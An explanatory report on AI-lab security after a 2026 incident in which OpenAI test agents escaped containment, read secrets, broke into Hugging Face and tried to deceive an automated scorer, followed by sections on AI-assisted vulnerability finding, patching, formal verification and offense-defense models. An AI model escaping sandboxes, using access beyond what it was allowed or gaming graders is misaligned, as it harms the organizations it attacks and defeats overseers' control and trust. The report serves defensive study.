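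A new rule about stopping tests may matter as much as the monitors. When responders get one of the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If OpenAI had applied that rule to the July 19 alert, staff would have paused the tests by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But that alert was about unusual account activity and might not have counted as severe at the time.

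The rule would have made the clearest difference on June 27, when responders knew that a test was causing the activity and treated this as a reason to let it continue. OpenAI's planned criteria for raising an alarm include attempts to bypass a security boundary and unauthorized cooperation between separate runs. Under those criteria, responders would have had reason to stop the test once they traced the activity to it.

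OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. It reports that the production ChatGPT setup, with its usual instructions, can make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer. The setup helps a lab control its own agents, but it would do nothing against a thief, who could run a stolen model with any instructions. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

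### What an outside attacker could repeat

SANS Internet Storm Center urged readers to be skeptical of the early reports because OpenAI had deliberately turned down the safeguards, most of the techniques were familiar, and a company may benefit from announcing that its model is dangerously capable. Hugging Face has since reconstructed the attack partly from its own logs, and Wijk and colleagues have read the agents' reasoning, which resolves much of the last concern.

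OpenAI limited what the outside researchers could check. It chose the dates they could study, which left out the July 19 takeover of its own cluster, and it could redact non-public information from their report. It also did not ask them to assess how well it had detected or investigated the incident. Most of the delays in the table therefore come from OpenAI's own account, with some checking by outside advisers it had hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI has little reason to invent such embarrassing delays, but it could have left out others.

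The attack on OpenAI's own systems is fairly alarming evidence of what could happen after a spy broke in or a bribed employee let someone in, but it is little evidence of whether an outsider could get in. A spy would have had to break in first, whereas the agents started inside OpenAI's research environment with permission to run code and credentials for the package service. They also had far more computing power than an ordinary customer gets, and weeks in which to share what they had learned.

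The agents had no such head start at Hugging Face. They came in from the internet, using credentials that anyone could have found and vulnerabilities they had discovered themselves. An outside attacker with similar models and enough money for computing could have done the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the AI Security Institute's newest test network cost about $50. At that price, 700 agents would cost $35,000. The agents in July worked for days with unusually large budgets, so their true cost was probably much higher. But even 100 times $35,000, or $3.5 million, is within the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard state-backed operation. An attacker would find it harder to get such a model without its safeguards than to pay for the computing.

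Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, told the Black Hat security conference in August that he expects attackers to build groups of agents like these deliberately, according to Axios. Such a group might be harder to catch. OpenAI found that its agents tried to deceive the automated scorer but made little effort to hide from human reviewers, whereas a spy's main aim would be to go unnoticed. Most companies could therefore take longer than Hugging Face's two days to respond to a careful intruder.

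A deliberate attacker could also do more harm. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents tried a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. A deliberate attacker with the same access might have altered files that many other organizations download.

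The agents came close to sabotage at OpenAI. They replaced a trusted file in the package service with one of their own to try to get a test machine to run it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

Anthropic then found three cases of unauthorized access in its own tests, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

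## How can a lab use AI to find and fix its own weaknesses?

In principle, OpenAI and Hugging Face could have found the flaws that AI agents used against them in July 2026 by first pointing a capable model at their own systems. But a flaw stays open until someone has confirmed it, written a fix, tested the fix and installed it on every affected machine. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than the work that follows. Most of the public evidence for this comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, rather than from the labs' own systems.

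### Listing what needs defending

A lab first needs an inventory of its programs, servers, accounts and outside services, with someone responsible for each. The lab might easily omit something like OpenAI's help forum, which ran on another company's software and was how the Hacktron researchers got in.

Models help with the inventory because they can read far more configuration files and cloud settings than a person has time for. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions a tool that maps a company's code and picks out likely targets for attack. But the files leave out things that only the staff know, such as whether an old server is still useful, who would object if it were removed, and which data the company most needs to protect.

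An inventory also shows what a lab could remove, and a lab never has to patch a feature it has removed, however good attackers' models become. In October 2026, Claude flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects during work to shrink their attack surface (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). Some protections were switched off without any warning, and the work led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program that engineers use to log in to servers remotely (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*). The security researcher Halvar Flake commented that "attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works".

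### Searching and confirming

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source developers search important software for flaws with Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model, as Epoch AI warned about the same period.

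A lab can also find flaws in software it can't fix itself. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that an unreleased internal model built against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. A lab's staff probably use several of these every day. If the lab finds a flaw in one, it usually has to tell the maker and wait for a patch. In the meantime, it can sometimes protect itself by switching off the affected feature or limiting who can reach the affected machines.

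A search for weaknesses produces a list of suspected flaws that someone has to check. A program can do much of the checking for memory errors, which are mistakes that let software read or write memory it should not touch. The tester runs the suspicious input while a monitoring tool checks for forbidden reads and writes. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's team concentrated on memory errors in an early search because they are the easiest to confirm objectively. A flaw in a permission rule is harder to confirm, because only someone who knows what the lab intended can say whether, for example, contractors should be able to open a folder of training code.

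Anthropic uses six outside security firms to check what its models find in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The firms had reviewed 5,008 by August 26, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), so they reviewed about 1,400 more in ten weeks. Over roughly the same period, the models added nearly 12,000 candidates. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

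The firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed candidates to be real. This figure slightly overstates how useful the findings are, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. The model also tends to overrate how serious a flaw is. In May, outside reviewers confirmed that 91% of the flaws it had rated high or critical were real, but agreed with the rating for only 62%.

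Some maintainers reject more of the reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Other projects, whose code has had less scrutiny than curl's, would probably reject a smaller share. A lab checking its own code also has an advantage over an outside firm, because it can ask the engineers who wrote the code what the code is meant to do.

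### Writing and testing the fix

Models can propose fixes too, but people need to check them carefully. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws in real software. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Both models had low success rates. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place.

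The researchers concluded that heavily automated repair was, at the time, more likely to change a program's behavior, hide old flaws or add new ones than to fix the intended flaw. They tested only six deliberately difficult flaws, and labs now have stronger models. Models probably do better on routine repairs, such as correcting a setting or updating an old component. Still, a lab would be unwise to let a model patch the software that protects its weights without having an expert read the change.

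A model that writes both the patch and its test can make the same wrong assumption in both. A lab could instead ask a separate model to attack the patched program, starting with the original exploit and then trying variations on it. That would catch many incomplete fixes, but it would not show whether the patch had broken something users rely on. With Anthropic's *Claude Security*, which searches a company's code and proposes fixes, a person reviews each change and decides whether to ship it.

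### How large the backlog is

Anthropic's dashboard shows how slowly fixes arrive when the people writing them are often volunteers. The May figures in this table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
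| Flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent directly to maintainers may be false alarms, and Anthropic may miss some fixes.

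Maintainers need more than reminders. In May, serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports that curl's lead developer said security reports had doubled in a year. Each report takes a maintainer's time, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he points out that the number marked as fixed had grown by only 15 since early September.

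Anthropic's ledger lists 217 fixes, while its dashboard lists 629 as of the same day. Anthropic keeps most details of a flaw out of the ledger until the deadline for publishing them has passed, which may explain part of the difference. Depending on which count is right, between 4% and 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had a known fix. Either figure supports Garrity's main point that repair is far behind discovery.

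Garrity is less convincing about duplicates. He takes the more than 1,600 in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The total therefore shows that Anthropic's models reported many bugs more than once, and is little evidence of how often outsiders found them.

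The ledger also leaves out much of Glasswing's benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Companies seem to repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair open-source software. In three weeks last spring, Claude Security's users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing code they controlled instead of waiting for volunteers.

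That comparison is rough because nobody has published how serious those flaws were or how many companies were involved. But a lab could reasonably expect flaws in its own code to be fixed at the faster pace and flaws in the open-source libraries it uses at the slower one. It can speed up the slower repairs by having its own engineers write patches for those libraries. Money also helps the volunteers who maintain them more than another list of bugs does.

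OpenAI's Project Daybreak also aims to fix flaws. According to Mierczuk and colleagues, OpenAI announced it in June 2026 with partners who want to "Patch the Planet". In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) said that firms including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike would use its models to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. OpenAI stressed that reporting a flaw protects nobody until the fix is in use. It did not say how many fixes the program had produced, so outsiders can't compare Daybreak's results with Glasswing's.

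### Installing patches before attackers strike

Releasing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program, and AI makes that comparison faster. They may start even earlier if news of the flaw leaks before the patch is ready.

Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws had already leaked, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, as TechTarget reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

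By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The defenders seem to have acted in time, perhaps because so many people knew about the vulnerability. A lab in the same position could take an exposed internal service offline for a day, which would do much less harm than losing its code. This would be harder with a service that millions of customers use.

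Anthropic waits 90 days after reporting a flaw before publishing the details. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days does little good if an attacker finds it on day 20. But only an eighth of Anthropic's reports had led to patches by November, so a shorter wait could also give attackers details of unfixed flaws, unless maintainers speed up or Anthropic makes exceptions.

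Organizations also have far more patches to install than before. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that public records listed more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November.

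Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. At that rate, they would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, and a lab that could identify those in advance could leave nearly all the rest for later. Models can help by checking which flaws an attacker could reach from outside the lab's network. But the 1.4% counts only attacks that someone noticed, and a state-backed team would try hard to hide its best exploits.

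A US patching rule from June 2026 sets a three-day deadline. Organizations typically take three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to a Moody's finding that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Going from three months to three days would mean patching about 30 times faster, which a lab could not do safely just by skipping tests.

Hurried patches can take systems down. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). The companies and the government said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or that the outages were linked. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to its rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026).

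Even a small risk per patch adds up. Suppose each patch has an independent 1% chance of causing an outage. A lab that installs 50 in a month has about a 39% chance of at least one outage, and a lab that installs 500 is almost certain to have one. To limit the damage, engineers can install a patch on a few machines first and watch for problems before they update the others. AI can help watch those machines, but the others stay vulnerable until they are updated.

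### Attacking the lab's own sandboxes

OpenAI says it is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its sandboxes. The task suits AI because it works like a capture-the-flag puzzle, with a harmless marker outside the sandbox as the flag. If a model inside retrieves the marker, engineers close the route it used and run the test again. They can also repeat the test whenever someone changes the sandbox, which would be very expensive with human testers.

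Such a test might have prevented much of the July attack. If OpenAI had attacked its rebuilt package service with capable models before it resumed its cybersecurity tests, it might have found the opening that let its agents back onto the internet. But those agents shared what they learned, so a single model might have missed the opening. A realistic test needs many cooperating models and a lot of computing power.

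Models have already found flaws in software that companies use to isolate untrusted code. Anthropic's dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and a medium-severity one in runc, which runs containers, a lighter form of isolation. Either flaw could let code inside the isolated area affect the machine outside it. A lab that relies on one layer of isolation is therefore exposed if someone finds another such flaw.

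These tests need their own safety barriers, because a model that succeeds has actually escaped containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a wrong setting in another company's test environment gave internet access to the Claude models that broke into real organizations during tests. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since strengthened its sandboxes and added real-time monitoring.

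Some evidence suggests that automated attackers can match people, but it comes from tests of content filters rather than network defenses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed a goal to automate the search for ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. It aimed to do at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic tested the system against bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. A tester can attack a filter by repeatedly sending text, with no risk to other systems. Escaping from a network takes more steps and can do damage, so success against filters is only weak evidence that automated testers could replace skilled people in testing network defenses.

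### Removing whole classes of flaw

A lab that fixes flaws one at a time can fall further behind if its models find new ones faster than its staff can repair them. It can avoid some of this work by making a whole type of flaw impossible.

Memory errors are the main candidate. Much of the software that runs the internet is written in C and C++, older languages that make programmers manage memory themselves. Languages such as Rust check most of this automatically and reject code that breaks the rules. In November, Anthropic's dashboard listed roughly 90 flaws that had entries in the main public catalog, and about two-thirds of them were memory errors. The share across all software may be lower, because Anthropic's team started with the flaws that were easiest to confirm.

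Rewriting old programs in safer languages would prevent many memory errors, but it takes years and annoys people who depend on the old behavior. AI could do much of the rewriting. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress on behalf of an industry group that includes the major labs, lists this among the ways defenders can use AI. Engineers can check a rewritten program by running it and the original on the same millions of inputs and comparing the results. Some memory errors can remain even in a safer language. Firecracker, for example, is written mostly in Rust, which lets programmers switch off some safety checks when they need direct control of the hardware.

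Formal verification can establish more than ordinary testing, which only shows that a program behaved correctly on the inputs someone tried. An engineer specifies a property the program should have, such as never reading past the end of a file, and someone writes a mathematical proof that the program has it for every input the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof.

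Formal verification has traditionally taken an enormous amount of labor. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its proof took 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 435 lines of code per person-year. astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. At seL4's pace, a 200,000-line program would take about 460 person-years, which almost nobody would pay for.

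AI models are well suited to writing formal proofs because nobody has to trust their output. A proof checker rejects any invalid attempt, so a model can keep trying until it produces a valid proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this made proof writing one of the best uses for language models. At first, the models still needed close supervision. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification firm Galois, describes an early version of Claude Code that completed many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

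*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

The proofs have important limits. For a library that supports RISC-V chips, Anthropic and Theorem proved that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover longer inputs. Because the test programs do only one thing at a time, it also does not cover flaws that appear only when two tasks interfere with each other. The seL4 proof is much stronger because it shows that the code does everything its specification requires, rather than just avoiding one kind of crash. Comparing the 20 person-years spent on seL4 with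 the effort Claude needed for one proof would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

Even so, 123 libraries is a lot for a method that few organizations could afford before. Memory errors in basic libraries are also among the flaws AI models find most easily, so proving their absence removes some of the easiest targets. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security may eventually depend on such proofs rather than on racing to patch each new flaw. Galois sells this kind of work, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but the PHP emergency and the backlog of unpatched flaws support its complaint about patching.

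### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property written in its specification, and that property may be the wrong one. Suppose an engineer proves that a file server never reads outside its assigned memory. The server could still send model weights to anyone who asks, because the proof doesn't cover permission checks. If a model writes both the property and the proof, it may choose a property that is easy to prove but not very useful. People therefore have to read the specification, though that takes much less time than reading all the code.

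Engineers can also misconfigure software that has no bugs. The wrong setting that let Claude reach the internet would have done the same harm even if engineers had proved every program in that environment correct. A lab can write rules for its settings and have a program check that the settings follow them, but the rules cover only mistakes that somebody expected.

A proof that software works as specified doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Hugging Face's attackers began with users' credentials from a public dataset, and even a verified login program would have accepted those credentials because they were valid. SANS Internet Storm Center drew two older lessons from the attack, which were to isolate anything that runs code and to monitor the passwords, keys and machine accounts that let an intruder move further in.

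Finally, engineers need a new proof each time they change a program, and a lab's research code may change many times a day. Formal verification makes most sense for small, stable programs that guard something valuable, such as the one that controls who may open a weights file, and much less sense for short-lived experiments.

### What labs publish about their own repairs

The labs publish far less about their own systems than about other people's software. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). It has also set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published a comparable count.

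The 18,000 figure is encouraging because it shows that Anthropic is fixing a lot, but it is a poor measure of how safe the company is. EconoTimes does not report how many issues remain open, how serious the fixed ones were, how long they had existed or how many of them AI found. An issue could be anything from a serious flaw near the model weights to an out-of-date program on a spare laptop. In its announcement of Claude Code Security, Anthropic said that it uses Claude to review its own code and finds it "extremely effective", but gave no numbers.

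OpenAI has described its methods but not their results. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says the company used AI agents to help detect and respond to threats, and had hired the security firm SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The simulated attacks may have prevented other break-ins, but they did not lead OpenAI to close the routes its own agents used in the July 2026 attack, more than a year later.

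A report would be more useful if it included how long serious flaws stay open, from discovery until every affected machine has the fix, how many are still open, and how often simulated attackers reach the weights. A lab has good reason not to publish a list of its unfixed flaws, but an average repair time would give attackers little help. Without such figures, outsiders can see that labs have very good tools for finding their weaknesses but can't tell whether labs fix them any faster than everyone else.

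## Does AI favor the attacker or the defender when both have it?

Even if a lab and a group trying to steal from it have equally good AI models, the models could help one side more, because breaking into a system and protecting it are different jobs. Scholars call this the offense-defense balance, meaning what an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If an attacker needs $3 million to get past $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1 and favors the defender.

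The balance between attacker and defender can differ between two targets in the same company. Rebecca Slayton argues, in an article on the Belfer Center's website, that the balance makes sense only for a specific operation, with a specific goal, between specific adversaries. A lab may be able to protect weights on a few machines quite cheaply but have little chance of protecting research notes on thousands of laptops. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews nine arguments for each side and finds no single answer for cyber conflict as a whole. Researchers have had more success assessing a narrower contest, the race to find flaws in software.

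### The classic arguments

An attacker needs only one way into a lab, so defenders have to guard them all. If a lab has 1,000 possible entry points and each is 99.9% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. AI could make this worse by letting attackers try more entry points. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most steps of an attack used to need skilled people, which limited how many attacks anyone could carry out. If AI does that work, organizations that were once too unimportant to attract skilled hackers, including some of a frontier lab's suppliers, may start to face sophisticated attacks.

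Defenders own the system, so they can read its code and settings, watch its traffic and remove whatever they don't need, while an outsider has to guess at much of this. Once a lab has permanently fixed a flaw on all its machines, no attacker can use it against that lab, no matter how much they spent finding it.

The claim that an attacker needs only one way in also gets weaker after the break-in, because each further step gives the defender another chance to notice the intruder.

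Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why AI might take away an old advantage of attackers. Automated tools used to miss many flaws that an expert could find by reading the code. An attacker could have an expert spend months looking for one such flaw, but Mozilla couldn't spend that long on every part of Firefox. If models make these flaws easy to find, Mozilla can fix them, and attackers gain little from months of searching. Mozilla did this work as Anthropic's partner, so it has some reason to make the results sound good, but reporting them also meant admitting to 271 vulnerabilities in its own browser.

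### Could defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Mozilla's optimism depends on programs having few enough flaws that defenders can find nearly all of them. Fixing five flaws halves an attacker's options in a program with ten, but makes no noticeable difference in one with 10,000.

Security researchers have argued about this for more than twenty years. Rescorla reasoned in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that if a program's flaws were running out, people should find fewer of them over time. He fitted statistical models to the records of several programs and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. If it did stay constant, finding and fixing flaws may not be making software safer.

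Rescorla also argued that publishing a fix tells attackers about the flaw while many users have yet to install the fix. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw independently. Let p be the chance of that, C₁ the damage attackers do while they alone know of the flaw, and C₂ the damage after it becomes public. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if p × (C₁ + C₂) is greater than C₂. If C₁ is a quarter of C₂, p has to be above 80%.

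This second argument is weaker for a lab's own code. The lab can fix that code on all its machines before anyone outside hears of the flaw, and it never has to publish anything. But the argument still applies to the outside software that every lab uses.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied to Rescorla with evidence that flaws seemed to be running out in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. A later analysis with more data found that the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated.

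Geer revived the argument in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014), proposing that the US government buy up the world's supply of vulnerabilities and get them all fixed. This makes sense only if the supply is limited. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Geer's belief that flaws are "scarce enough" for the plan to work, but concludes that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws.

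In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) took a position between the two. He thought flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so different people tend to find the same ones. For example, nobody noticed the Heartbleed flaw in a common encryption program for two years, and then two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Fixing the easily found flaws therefore helps more than the total number of flaws would suggest.

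Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offered another way to reconcile the two sides. It argued that people can find nearly all the flaws in one program if they study it hard enough, but that the world has an enormous amount of code, which changes quickly. Geer later wrote similarly that stable code under stable oversight can become free of flaws over time, although rapid change hinders it. This suggests that the small programs guarding a lab's weights could become nearly free of flaws if engineers seldom changed them, but research code that changes every day probably never will.

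The use of AI has produced new evidence for both sides. In *Vulns and LLMs* (2026), ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt, guesses that well-funded projects might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. It expects most other projects, which lack the money or the interest to do this, to become extremely easy to attack, and AI labs use software from both groups.

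A team at Arizona State University used older GPT models to search the core of the Linux operating system and found about 300 flaws, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026), a site run by the security company ESET. The team then organized the models' work better and found around 600. After it trained the models on the properties of known flaws, it found about 1,000. The software was the same each time, so the first search had missed at least two-thirds of the flaws. A lab whose model stops finding flaws may therefore have reached the model's limits, and it can't conclude that its code has none left.

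Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, proposed a better test than counting fixed issues on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026). When someone reports a flaw, he checks how long it had been in the code. If tools have found nearly all the old flaws, new reports should mostly concern recent code. In April 2026, curl's data showed no such change, and the project was not fixing fewer bugs either. Stenberg warns that one project is weak evidence, and tools have improved since April. But any lab could apply the same test to its own code.

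Even a very large number of flaws can shrink quickly if many have the same cause. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor recalls an old program in which every database request was vulnerable. His team wrote one safe function for making requests, moved all the old code to it, and banned any other method. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two. Gaynor works for Anthropic, whose models are producing much of the flood of vulnerability reports he discusses, but he advises relying less on fixing them one at a time.

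Any one program probably has a finite number of flaws, but more than a single search suggests. That is good for defenders in the long run, but it is unclear which side has the advantage while defenders are still searching.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws in a system. In its simplest model, a system has N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. Each flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses is a usable zero-day. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker has A × (N − D)/N zero-days on average.

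With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

| Flaws each side finds (of 10) | Average zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so nearly everything the attacker finds is a zero-day. After the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker has trouble finding one the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a border wall. Half a wall does little good because an army can march around it, so finishing the wall more than doubles its value.

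In this model, better AI tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides. They help attackers until defenders can find about half of the flaws, and then help defenders. Nobody knows how many flaws a system has, so nobody can be certain which half of the table it is in. Firefox may well be past the middle. An internal tool that no one has examined is probably near the top.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggested that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would help the defender. That seems to be happening. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports that in one large dataset from before modern AI, 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities had at least two independent discoverers within a year. In May 2026, Bagnall said in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the file-sharing project Samba was receiving maybe a third of its valid security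 bugs more than once. In the same source, Greg KH (2026), a leading Linux developer, reported that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it takes to get a fix merged. These figures come from different software and periods, so they are better evidence that overlap has risen than of how much it has risen.

But this overlap probably helps defenders less than the 2019 model implies, because the model treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. If an attacker finds the same flaw two days after the lab does and the fix takes two weeks, the attacker has 12 days to use it.

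### A toy model of the race

The following toy model includes repair time and uses illustrative numbers. A lab and an attacker both search for the same flaw. Each has a constant chance of finding it in any short period, at a rate of d per week for the lab and a per week for the attacker. With d = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the lab would take five weeks on average and the attacker ten. Once the lab finds the flaw, it needs L weeks to write, test and install the fix.

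The lab has to succeed twice. It must find the flaw first, which has a probability of d/(a + d). Then the attacker must fail to find it during the L weeks of repair, which has a probability of e^(−aL). The chance that the lab closes the flaw in time is therefore

[d/(a + d)] × e^(−aL).

| Case | d | a | L | Chance of closing the flaw in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 weeks | 45% |
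| Both sides search twice as fast | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 weeks | 30% |
| The lab also repairs twice as fast | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 weeks | 45% |
| The lab repairs four times as fast | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 week | 55% |

When both sides search twice as fast, the lab still finds the flaw first two times out of three. But it does worse overall, because the attacker can do twice as much searching during the four weeks of repair. To do as well as before, the lab has to speed up its repairs by as much as AI speeds up the search.

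The lab can't make up for slow repairs just by searching harder. With a = 0.2 and L = 4, even a lab that found every flaw instantly would close only 45% of them in time. Cutting the repair time to one week helps more than finding every flaw instantly, and it doesn't require a better model for finding flaws.

A lab may also have a head start, a period in which it can use a model that attackers can't match. Suppose the head start lasts H weeks, H is at least as long as L, and the attacker begins to search only when it ends. The lab is certain to close any flaw it finds in the first H − L weeks. If it hasn't found the flaw by then, the attacker gets there first with a probability of a/(a + d). The chance of closing the flaw in time becomes

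1 − [a/(a + d)] × e^(−d(H − L)).

With the faster search rates and a four-week repair time, this is about 98.6% for a lab with a 12-week head start and 30% for a lab with none.

A real system has many flaws, though. If it has 50 and they are independent, the chance that the lab closes all of them in time is 0.986^50, or about 50%. With 500 flaws, it is about one in a thousand. The old argument that an attacker needs only one way in still applies, even when the lab's head start lets it close almost any single flaw in time.

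The 12-week head start still helps the lab a great deal. It would reduce the number of flaws the attacker reaches in time to use them from 35 of the 50 to fewer than one, on average. The lab would need a head start of about 18.5 weeks to have a 95% chance of closing all 50 in time. If it kept the 12-week head start but cut its repair time from four weeks to one, that chance would rise from 50% to 81%.

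### Where the toy model goes wrong

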